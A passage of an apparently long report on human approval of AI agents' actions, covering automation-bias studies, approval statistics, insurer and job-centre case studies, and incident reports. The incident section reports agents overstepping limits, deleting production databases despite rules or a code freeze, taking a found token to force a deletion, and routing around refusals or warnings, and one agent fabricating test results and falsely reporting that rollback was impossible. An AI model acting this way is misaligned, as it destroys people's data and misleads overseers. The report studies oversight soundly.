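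The participants then questioned a language model that answered exactly three of the four questions correctly. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right. The participants' accuracy rose to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by accepting all of the model's answers.

Each of the 192 people had one question on which the model's answer was wrong, and 72 of them (38%) ended up with the right answer. But in 20 of those 72 cases, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation, and another 12 were slips, prior or outside knowledge, or cases where the person had learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, the person got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. Questioning the model therefore exposed about 21% of its mistakes and took about seven minutes per question.

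That is better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison. The result may also be hard to repeat with newer models. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work against a model that is wrong but consistent, or deceives competently.

### Explanations and evidence on both sides

Explanations are an obvious remedy, but they can make wrong advice more convincing, as citations did for the 46 doctors.

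In 2023 Vasconcelos and co-authors found that explanations did reduce overreliance in a maze task when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. This suggests that an approval screen should show things the engineer can check in seconds, such as the disk graph and the result of the last test restore. Three fluent paragraphs about why the deletion is safe would take longer to check and might do more harm than good.

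In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a larger change, which he calls evaluative AI. The AI gives evidence for and against each hypothesis the person is considering, and makes no recommendation. Suppose the shop's engineer suspects either a runaway log or a rise in orders. The agent might report that the log files grew by 40 gigabytes overnight while the orders table grew by 1%, which supports the first hypothesis and counts against the second. In a later experiment by Miller and co-authors, people who got evidence in this form made more accurate decisions than people who got a recommendation, but were slightly more likely to disregard correct help.

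In a study by Recchia and colleagues, half of the 192 participants read the model's arguments for both answers before they questioned it. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly (73% with the arguments and 69% without), but the participants who read the arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong. If the whole gap in overall accuracy came from those questions, they got about 46% of them right, compared with about 30% for the others.

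With the earlier figures, raising the catch rate by 16 percentage points would prevent another $80 of loss per proposal on the $500,000 deletion, but only about 3 cents on a step that could lose $200. Reading two short arguments might take a minute, or $1 of the engineer's time. So the agent should probably have to argue against the deletions it proposes, but not the restarts.

This estimate may be too generous, because the researchers had not planned to compare accuracy on the model's mistakes. The people who saw both arguments also stated confidence that matched their accuracy less closely. Recchia and colleagues cite a related experiment in which weaker language models acted as judges. Arguments for both sides made the judges more accurate when the stronger model was wrong, but less accurate when it was right. In the gate formula, this would raise both the catch rate *c* and the wrong-block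 rate *r*.

### More time to check

In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and let them use outside sources. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The participants gave a first answer, read the answer of a stronger model (GPT-4), and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. The model was again right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also got a list of questions to research, which the model had written to help them check its answer.

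| Participants | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| AI's answer and web search | 74% |
| AI's answer, research questions and web search | 73% |
| Web search without AI (10 people) | 73% |

At 20 minutes per question, each participant did about 16 hours of research. On average, they were no more accurate than someone who accepted every answer unread. They were also more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. They seem to have taken any support for one of the model's claims as support for its conclusion. Paying the second group of recruits a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this.

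The research questions didn't help, and may have done some harm among the first group of recruits. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Similarly, an agent that misdiagnosed the shop's problem could suggest checks that wouldn't reveal its mistake, such as confirming that the volume is really full.

Scores varied far more among the ten people who worked without AI than among the others. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to be sure, but the AI's answers may have helped the weakest participants and held back the strongest. If so, experienced engineers are the most likely to do worse when they see the AI's recommendation.

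For the shop, the kind of check seems to matter more than the time spent on it. An engineer who reads more logs to check the agent's account will find plenty of lines that fit it, because the disk really is full. But a test restore either brings back the old orders or doesn't, whatever the engineer expects. A rule that requires particular checks with clear results is therefore likely to work better than one that tells people to review carefully.

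Engineers also have information that the agent lacks. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people using a chatbot had done better than either the people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, those who questioned the chatbot for longer did worse. Part of the earlier gain may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the chatbot when they didn't. This strategy helps less as models answer more factual questions correctly, but an engineer may still know something that isn't in any log, such as that the auditor phoned this morning to ask for the 2021 orders. An approval screen could include a question about whether anyone has requested these records, as well as whether to proceed.

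### Planted test cases

Real threats are rare in airport baggage, so airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and then tells the screener whether they caught it. Screeners then have targets to find, and their managers can measure how many they catch. Wolfe and co-authors found in 2007 that short periods of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped observers find rare targets afterwards.

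The shop could do the same with harmful proposals. At $2 per review, one test a month would cost $24 a year. The software would have to cancel a planted request if the engineer approved it, and for safety the request should name a table that doesn't exist in the live system. Planting one during a real outage would be unwise, because a false proposal could delay the repair.

Making the tests realistic is harder. If every planted request is to delete the whole database, engineers will learn to spot planted requests rather than bad diagnoses. A better test would propose a plausible clean-up after a failed backup, which engineers could discover by opening the backup log. Writing such cases and continually changing them probably takes more work than reviewing them.

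Frequent tests also inflate the measured catch rate. If the engineer reviews only two real deletions a month, even one test a month makes a third of the requests harmful. For deletions, the inflated rate is acceptable because keeping the engineer alert matters more than measuring the catch rate accurately.

### A second reviewer

In Skitka's flight simulation, students with the aid followed about 65% of false directives. If two reviewers each made mistakes at that rate, independently of each other, both would follow a false directive about 42% of the time (0.65 × 0.65), so requiring a second approval would prevent about a third of the errors.

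In 2000, Skitka and co-authors compared two-person crews with people working alone in a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely to follow the aid's wrong directives and to miss events the aid failed to announce. Both crew members see the same aid, and each may rely on the other to check it, so their mistakes are not independent.

Training worked better in the same experiment. People who were taught about automation bias and the errors it causes followed fewer wrong directives, though they did not miss fewer unannounced events. So the EU AI Act's emphasis on awareness may have some value at an approval gate, where the main danger is following a wrong proposal. But a course on evaluating AI output was not enough to protect the doctors in Pakistan.

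The crew experiment does not rule out that a second reviewer could help by working separately. The shop could show one engineer the agent's proposal and give another only the disk graph, the logs and the question of what to do. If the second engineer doesn't also recommend the deletion, the software would hold it until the two have talked. This takes more time than a second click on "approve", but it keeps the second engineer from just agreeing with the agent. The idea is a guess based on the experiments with pilots, and it needs to be tested on planted cases.

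### Involving users in an agent's plan

In a 2025 experiment by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 248 people used a language-model agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight and paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. The researchers varied whether users took part in the planning, the execution, both or neither.

The agents worked well when the plan was good and users were involved in the execution where necessary. But users too easily trusted plans that merely seemed plausible. This is a problem for plan approval because an agent's plan nearly always seems plausible, even when the diagnosis behind it is wrong.

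The experiment therefore favours a second decision during execution over approval of the plan alone. Its participants were not spending their own money, though, and six tasks are too few to produce much approval fatigue. If the agent stopped at every step of every repair, the engineer would soon face the long series of requests in which Anthropic's testers did worst. Stopping again only before the deletion adds one request, and by then the software can also show facts missing from the plan, such as the number of orders the command would delete and the date of the newest one.

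## Approval records and surveys from systems in use

In experiments, researchers know which proposals are wrong because they planted them. Companies and public agencies have records of how people handle thousands of real requests in their own work, which experiments can't reproduce. But usually nobody has checked which of those requests were harmful, so the records mostly show how often people approved requests, without showing how many they should have rejected.

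### What Claude Code users approve

The most detailed figures for AI agents are from Claude Code. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of permission requests, each of which covers a single action such as running a command, compared with the 93% it reported in March. When the agent presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time.

Many users have also arranged to be asked less often. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing permission, a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a request, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic says that 5% of these rules allow any shell command, and another 43% allow whole programming languages such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can also delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks switched off.

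The approval rate covers only the requests that people still see, so it leaves out actions that an earlier rule already allows. If a shop's engineer once allowed all Python programs in order to run a harmless report, the agent could later delete old orders with a Python program and no request would appear. Claude Code's automatic review mode ignores such broad rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

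The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% means that the rejection rate fell by more than half. Users may have become less attentive, or newer models may propose fewer things worth refusing. The two figures may also cover different users.

Some people seem to have switched from approving an agent's actions to watching them. According to The Decoder, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users give the agent more freedom. *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports that, in the same study, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Watching may be a better use of attention when the agent is editing code, but an engineer watching a deletion will probably see it only once it has finished.

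### What an approval rate can prove

With the symbols of the gate formula, where *q* is the share of harmful proposals, *c* the catch rate and *r* the wrong-block rate:

approval rate = 1 − *q*·*c* − (1 − *q*)·*r*

If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests, and someone who never reads them approves 100%. We should therefore expect high approval rates from both good and bad reviewers.

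Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests, which is less than a perfect reviewer would approve at that rate of danger. Of the 30 requests they reject in every 1,000, at most one can be dangerous. They must reject the rest for other reasons, perhaps because the agent picked the wrong file or the user changed their mind. Anthropic thinks the 97% approval rate suggests that many users click by reflex. This is probably true, but the finding that 1,053 testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands is much better evidence for it.

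An approval rate does prove something when harmful proposals are common, because nobody can block more harmful proposals than they reject in total:

*c* ≤ (1 − approval rate) / *q*

If separate tests showed that 10% of an agent's proposals were harmful, a 97% approval rate would mean that reviewers caught at most 30% of the harmful ones. If only one in 1,000 were harmful, reviewers with the same approval rate could have caught anywhere from none to all of them. An organisation therefore has to test the agent before it can use the approval log to judge how well reviewers catch harmful proposals.

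### Why users reject plans more often than commands

Attention plausibly explains part of the gap between plans and commands, since plans are rarer and arrive before the work has started, while requests to run commands interrupt it. But several other causes would produce the same gap, so the 39% does not establish that people read plans properly and ignore commands.

A plan contains more to object to. Suppose a reviewer pays exactly the same attention to every step and rejects 3% of them, whether they arrive singly or as part of a plan. The chance of rejecting a plan with *n* steps is then

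1 − 0.97ⁿ

For 16 steps this is about 39%. Real steps aren't independent and many plans are shorter, so this can't fully explain the gap, but a large gap can arise without any difference in attention.

Users also lose little by rejecting a plan, which is often a way of asking for a revision, whereas a user who rejects a command in the middle of a repair has to work out what should happen instead. Once a user has corrected the plan, the commands that follow from it should need less correction. If so, the high rejection rate for plans partly explains the low rate for commands.

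Developers' accounts suggest that they mostly object to problems a plan would reveal. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, and 54% because its approach is wrong or too complicated. Only 34% said they step in because it is about to run a risky or destructive command. That figure may be lower because risky commands are rarer than misunderstandings, or because developers don't notice them.

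So the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch harmful plans. The shop's engineer might reject a plan because it restarts the wrong service first, then approve a revised version that still includes the deletion. Anthropic could test whether people examine plans better than single requests by planting the same destructive step in both and comparing how often users stop it.

### Harm in flagged sessions

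Anthropic also studied harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. It used only accounts whose holders had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 means damage to live systems, such as deleting rows from a production database.

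Harm at least that severe, which the user had not explicitly requested, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the sessions with the automatic reviewer. The gap remained at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These figures measure what we care about much more directly than an approval rate does. But the comparison isn't controlled, because users chose the mode themselves, and some choose it according to the danger. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who normally leaves approvals to the automatic reviewer but checks every step by hand when a session touches production infrastructure.

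If many users do this, serious harm will turn up more often in manual sessions even if both kinds of review are equally good. Suppose that 20% of flagged sessions that touch production end in serious harm in either mode, and that no other sessions do. If 30% of the manual sessions and 12% of the automatic ones touch production, the rates of serious harm will be 6% and 2.4%, almost exactly what Anthropic found.

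Another difficulty is that both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged in each mode. The safety system might flag more harmless sessions in automatic mode, for instance because sessions in that mode run longer and contain more commands. The extra harmless sessions would lower the 2.4% without preventing any harm.

The manual group may also include commands that nobody saw. Half of the command-line users have standing permissions, so a session can count as manually approved even though some of its commands ran without a request. The automatic reviewer is then being compared with the usual mixture of reading, clicking and standing permissions. That is reasonable for a company choosing a default setting, but the shop can't learn from it what happens when an engineer carefully reviews two deletions a month.

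The Gusto engineer presumably reads more carefully when production is at stake, a bias that should make manual review look better than it usually is. The experiment with testers agrees with the session figures, so the automatic reviewer probably prevents some harm, but the ratio of 6.3 to 2.4 is a poor estimate of how much.

### What developers report about their own reviewing

An approval log can't show how closely anyone read a request, so researchers have asked developers directly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of the 105 who said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, 64 (61%) also said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 65 of 97 (67%) said the same, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

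People who review code carefully may not be as careful when approving commands, because the tasks differ. Changed code can be read line by line on the screen, whereas a command's effects haven't happened yet and may never appear in the code. Still, developers who inspect the changed lines reported that they less often approved destructive commands without close review, perhaps because they are used to having something definite to check.

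The 61% sounds somewhat worse than it is, because it includes anyone who often approved even one of seven types of action without close review, and some of those types are ordinary, such as accessing the internet. For individual types, the share of all respondents who did this ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for internet access and connected tools.

We can learn something from how these habits overlap. If they were independent, even a rate of 21% for each of the seven types would mean that 81% of developers had at least one such habit:

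1 − 0.79⁷ ≈ 0.81

The actual figure for all respondents was 64%, so the careless approvals are concentrated among some of the developers. In the same survey, differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between activities explained about 2%. The protection an approval gate provides may therefore depend a good deal on who is on call.

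Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Awareness is unlikely to make people careless, and some other difference between the groups may explain the gap. Still, the result is discouraging because Article 14 of the EU AI Act relies on overseers being aware of automation bias.

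These findings rely on developers' self-reports. The researchers discarded about two-thirds of 583 submissions, mostly because respondents had apparently rushed, and the survey had no questions about standing permissions. Approving a familiar, harmless command without close review is also often sensible.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked more directly how people decide. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

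| What practitioners said | Share |
|---|---|
| I read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I check requests to write, delete or gain more privileges more closely | 76.6% |

The last row supports asking people to approve only irreversible steps, since it suggests that they already save their attention for such requests. In the same survey, 69.2% of respondents were less willing to grant permission to delete files, and 23.4% said they would never grant it. One interviewee preferred to do any justified deletion personally, as AWS requires of its customers.

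But the survey answers are hard to reconcile with the experiment on testers. If the 47.7% who say they read carefully caught every dangerous command and everyone else missed them all, the catch rate would be about 48%. The testers caught 13.6%. They were different people with less to lose, but the most likely explanation is still that people read less carefully than they believe, or that careful reading often isn't enough.

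Deadlines make people less careful too. One interviewee, describing work due in three hours, said they would read nothing, test the result and ship it. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. This is another problem with Microsoft's advice to let an agent act alone on whatever the team always approves, because a month of approvals during a busy season may mainly reflect the team's workload.

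Rules written in advance don't obviously solve the problem. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules the participants wrote beforehand blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to a model. Participants set most of the rules to "ask", so they still had to make the decisions during the day, and a human explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

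An agent can also respond to a refusal by trying another way to do the same thing. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and took a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach still respected the limits. If the shop's engineer refuses to let the agent delete the old orders, the agent might shorten their retention period instead, which would still delete them. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users say whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. The shop's engineer could refuse the whole approach by saying "do not remove order records by any means".

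### Cigna's doctors

People were approving the output of software long before AI agents existed. In 2023 the investigative news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on PxDx, a system used by the American health insurer Cigna. The software compares the test or treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair isn't on Cigna's list of accepted combinations, the claim goes to a company doctor, who signs the denial.

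According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said a batch of 50 took only 10 seconds.

Review time is much stronger evidence of rubber-stamping than approval rate. An excellent reviewer may agree with good software 99.9% of the time, but nobody can examine a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Review time doesn't, however, measure how many denials were wrong. Matching codes against a list may almost always give the right answer, in which case the reviewer's signature adds nothing and does no harm.

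Cigna Healthcare (2023) disputes the reporting. It says PxDx is simple matching software, not AI, that covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays the vast majority of the claims it reviews. According to Cigna, denials through PxDx make up less than 1% of all its claims. It adds that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it, and that patients treated within its network shouldn't receive a bill. These are fair points about the amount of harm, but they don't explain how a doctor can review a claim in about a second.

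The cost of review explains it better. Former executives told ProPublica that the usual process for denying a claim, which involved a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests themselves. In one case Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would save $2.4 million a year by denying 17,800 claims. That is about $135 per claim, which a proper review would have used up.

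In the gate formula, one party both pays for the review and suffers the harm. Here the insurer pays for the review and saves money when it denies a claim, while the patient or the clinic is harmed by a wrong denial. Cigna therefore has little financial reason to have its doctors review claims more slowly. The shop's owner has a reason to pay for careful review, because the owner loses the orders if an engineer approves a bad deletion.

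A denial can be reversed on appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. For the others, a wrong denial is permanent in practice, so the option to appeal does little to justify a weak review. ProPublica describes a patient who did appeal, after Cigna denied a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

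The courts have not settled whether the practice was lawful. Courthouse News reports that a federal judge in California let some claims against Cigna proceed, given the company's own requirement that a doctor evaluate whether care is necessary. The parties were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

### Poland's job centres

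From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. People in the third profile, about a third of the total, were shut out of most programmes. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers. The software then computed a profile, which the clerk could change.

Clerks changed only 0.58% of the computed profiles, although 49.3% of clerks had changed at least one, according to ministry figures cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The two figures are consistent, because in 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per clerk, so a rate of 0.58% would average between one and two changes per clerk.

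AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports an official evaluation in which 44% of local job centres called the profiles useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. But clerks had reasons to accept a profile even if they doubted it. Accepting it took no effort, while changing it meant typing a justification that the ministry could inspect, and the software warned clerks that it recorded every change. According to AlgorithmWatch, they were also short of time and feared trouble from their supervisors if someone later questioned the decision.

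The 0.58% still understates the clerks' influence, because they also decided what went into the computer. The software offered 22 answers to the question of what made it hard to find work, and homelessness wasn't one of them. For homeless people, one clerk described ticking "too much competition" if the problem seemed to be the missing address, and "lack of job search skills" if it was hygiene. Clerks could also steer the interview or skip a question when they thought they knew the answer. In 2015, 69% of the 16-question interviews took four minutes or less.

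An approval log would not show how an engineer's request influenced the agent's proposal. At the shop, an engineer who starts an investigation with "the disk is full again, find something to delete" has shaped the proposal before the agent reads any logs. If the engineer then approves it unchanged, it will look as if the agent made the decision alone.

### Doctors who override drug alerts

Hospital software alerts doctors when they order a drug that the patient is allergic to or that combines dangerously with another drug. Doctors usually override these alerts. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and co-authors found override rates between 49% and 96%, depending on the study.

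In all three cases, people mostly choose whatever lets them carry on with their work. The Polish clerk finishes the interview by accepting the computer's answer, the doctor finishes the prescription by rejecting the alert, and the Claude Code user continues by approving. Because doctors mostly reject the alerts, a general habit of deferring to computers doesn't explain all three cases. The design of the approval step may matter as much as people's opinion of the machine.

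Frequent overriding of alerts isn't always a mistake. A 2014 study by Nanji and co-authors covered more than 157,000 alerts to doctors treating outpatients. The doctors overrode about 53% of the alerts, and the researchers judged about 53% of a sample of these overrides appropriate. The results for two kinds of alert were very different.

| Alert | Share overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
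|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% |

Doctors were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts and nearly always wrong to override the kidney alerts, a difference that the first column doesn't show. The researchers found it by judging individual decisions against the patients' records. An organisation with an approval log could review a sample of a hundred approvals in the same way, and would learn far more than from its approval rate.

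The allergy alerts also suggest why people stop reading warnings. More than two-thirds of these alerts were safe to ignore, so a doctor who clicks through them will usually be right, and may do the same with the kidney alert. The shop could encourage the same habit by putting a red warning on every restart.

### The case against requiring human oversight

The legal scholar Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such evidence undermines a large body of law. He examined 41 policies from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He concludes that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies do harm by making it acceptable to use flawed systems.

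The mechanism is clearest in laws against "solely" automated decisions, which make up 20 of the 41 policies. Under such a law, an agency that wants to use a doubtful algorithm can add a clerk who confirms each result. The decision is then no longer solely automated, but the algorithm's errors remain. If something goes wrong, the agency and the seller can blame the clerk.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on the operators, although a light on their control panel had misled them into thinking a valve was closed.

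The Cigna case supports Green's argument, since the doctor's signature appears on a letter about a claim the doctor probably never read. The Polish case also supports it but complicates Elish's account, because the clerks feared blame for disagreeing with the computer and accepting its answer was the safe choice. A designer could reduce this imbalance by asking for a reason for approvals as well as refusals. If the shop's engineer must write a sentence to refuse a deletion, the software should require at least one to approve it.

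The best reply to Green is that people sometimes catch an algorithm's errors in real work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child abuse see a computed risk score before they decide whether to open an investigation. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga and co-authors found in 2020 that the staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault and some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

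Unlike Cigna's doctors, the staff in Allegheny County had their own grounds for doubting a score, because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) likewise argues that research has concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected the conditions in which people work. Her study of the Polish system identifies policy, organisational, professional and technological factors that shape oversight. An agency can change many of these factors, for example by giving clerks more time or no longer treating each disagreement as suspicious.

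This weakens Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but it leaves most of his proposal intact. He would keep human oversight, but before an agency uses an algorithm, he wants it to justify in writing why it should use one at all, give evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval. The gate formula leads to a similar conclusion, since a weak reviewer can reduce the losses from a step that the organisation still should not allow.

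The end of the Polish system gives this approach some support. The clerks' right to change a profile did little to correct the system. A digital rights group went to court to obtain the scoring rules, and the state's auditors found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled against it, but on the rather formal ground that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data it could use. This took more than four years, whereas Green's version would have put the scrutiny before the launch. The ministry would have had to show that clerks would correct wrong profiles, perhaps by giving them some deliberately wrong ones in a trial.

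## Reports of incidents in which data or services were lost

Incident reports, unlike approval records, are written after someone has lost data or a service. In some cases no approval gate existed, and in others the agent's credentials let it bypass the gate. Sometimes a person let a destructive step go ahead without reading it, or carried out an agent's wrong advice by hand. In several of the incidents, a person asked to approve the step would probably have said yes, although an approval step looks like the obvious remedy in nearly all the reports.

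### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building software with an agent from the coding platform Replit and had declared a code freeze. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent reportedly deleted a live production database despite repeated instructions not to change anything, and also produced fake data and test results.

The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, so nothing blocked the agent from changing the database. The agent was working in a development environment but could also access the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that this "should never be possible". Replit then began separating development and production databases automatically, which protects data better than a more strongly worded freeze would.

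The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so he couldn't roll it back, but the rollback worked. The false report could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, since someone who believed it might have stopped looking for a copy. An agent can make the same mistake before it acts, so an engineer shouldn't rely on its word about whether a step is reversible.

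*AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an agent deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. The agent had access to the production server and was unsupervised, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

### Kiro and the AWS outage

In December 2025 an AWS service went down after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, work on a problem. The *Financial Times* reported this, citing four unnamed people, and Amazon published a rebuttal. The table takes the newspaper's account from The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* and TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, and the company's account from Amazon.

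| | The newspaper's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro act without intervening, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment | Someone had misconfigured a role, which could happen with any tool |
| Size | A 13-hour outage | One service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Other outages involving AI tools | At least one | None |

The two explanations could both be true, since a person may have given Kiro too much access and Kiro may then have selected deletion as the fix. Amazon is right that anyone with that role could have deleted the environment, but a person would still have had to decide that deleting it was a sensible way to solve the problem.

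It is less clear whether a gate existed. *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* says that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off on its changes, but that it had the permissions of the engineer operating it. The Decoder says AWS made peer review mandatory only after the incident, and Amazon lists mandatory review for production access among its new safeguards. Perhaps changes made the usual way needed sign-off, but the engineer's permissions also allowed changes without it. The shop would have the same problem if an engineer lent the agent a login that could skip the approval screen.

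### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental businesses use to manage their bookings. On 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy used for testing. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes what happened:

1. The agent found that a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database.
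2. It looked for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses.
3. It sent Railway a single command. The token covered the whole account, so Railway's software carried out the command without asking for confirmation.
4. The volume held the production data, and the backups disappeared with it. The deletion took nine seconds.

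The project's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own motives is weak evidence, but this one fits the other facts.

When Crane posted, he still thought that three months of bookings were gone and that his customers were facing people who had come to collect cars. Railway later recovered the data. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that anyone who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, whereas a deletion sent by a program took effect immediately and was apparently permanent. On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that the 48-hour delay now applies to both.

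Crane says Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted. Railway's Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but Railway hadn't made the choice obvious. The tokens he describes were limited by workspace, project or environment, not by operation, so a token for managing production web addresses might still have been able to delete production data.

An approval request might not have saved the database either, because the command identified the volume only by a long code and the agent believed it was deleting something in staging. Crane would have had to look up the code to discover the mistake. A useful request would have shown what the volume contained and when someone last used it.

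Another Railway customer, johanstivenrengifo, reports in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that the platform's built-in agent deleted the database and set up an empty one after being asked to analyse a connection error. If that is accurate, a request for a diagnosis led directly to an irreversible change. But Abdelwahab says that Railway's agent holds every destructive operation for the user to review. The customer may have approved the step without realising what it did, or the review may have failed, and it is impossible to tell which from a single forum post.

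### The test copy that led to the real files

In September 2026, Claude Code deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in just over 100 seconds, according to *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026). *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) adds that the agent had been explicitly told to change only a test copy of the project. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which are links that make a folder stored elsewhere look like part of the current one. These links led from the test copy to the real files.

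The story rests on one developer's report, but it is a good example of a limit that depends on a folder's name. A reviewer who saw a command to delete something inside the test copy would have recognised the permitted folder and probably approved the command. If the agent had run under a Windows account that could write only to the copy, Windows would have blocked it from deleting the real files, whatever path it used.

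*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for the test one, and backups restored only part of the data. Prisma, which makes database tools, points out that warnings do little to prevent such mistakes. When its tool stopped because continuing could lose data, the error message named the option for ignoring the warning, so an agent trying to finish its task could add that option without human approval.

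### A Terraform deletion that nobody checked

Alexey Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes a human approval step that failed because nobody used it. Grigorev runs online courses in data engineering. In February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move another website to AWS. He put it in the same Terraform setup as the course platform to save perhaps $5–10 a month, although the agent had advised him to keep the two separate.

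Grigorev had recently changed computers and left behind the state file, Terraform's record of what exists, so when he let the agent plan and apply the changes, Terraform began to create everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it, then told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

While the agent was doing that, Grigorev transferred an archive containing the old state file. He didn't notice that the agent had unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. The agent then said it would run `terraform destroy`, because removing the resources through Terraform "would be cleaner and simpler". This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it continue. The command destroyed the platform's database, network, servers and automatic snapshots.

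Grigorev describes the command as auto-approved, so Terraform didn't wait for anyone to type "yes". The remaining safeguard was his attention to the agent's messages. He saw the important one, but it explained why the method was tidy and didn't list what the command would destroy. Terraform's plan would have listed the production database.

His permission was also out of date, because Terraform's record of the resources it managed had changed since he agreed to remove the duplicates. Terraform would probably have rejected a plan saved before that change.

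Grigorev now reads every plan and runs the commands himself. He also turned on deletion protection and set up a nightly job that restores the latest backup to a new database and queries it. The nightly restore may be the most valuable change, because it doesn't depend on him reading plans carefully at 11 p.m., when the deletion happened.

### People who carried out wrong advice
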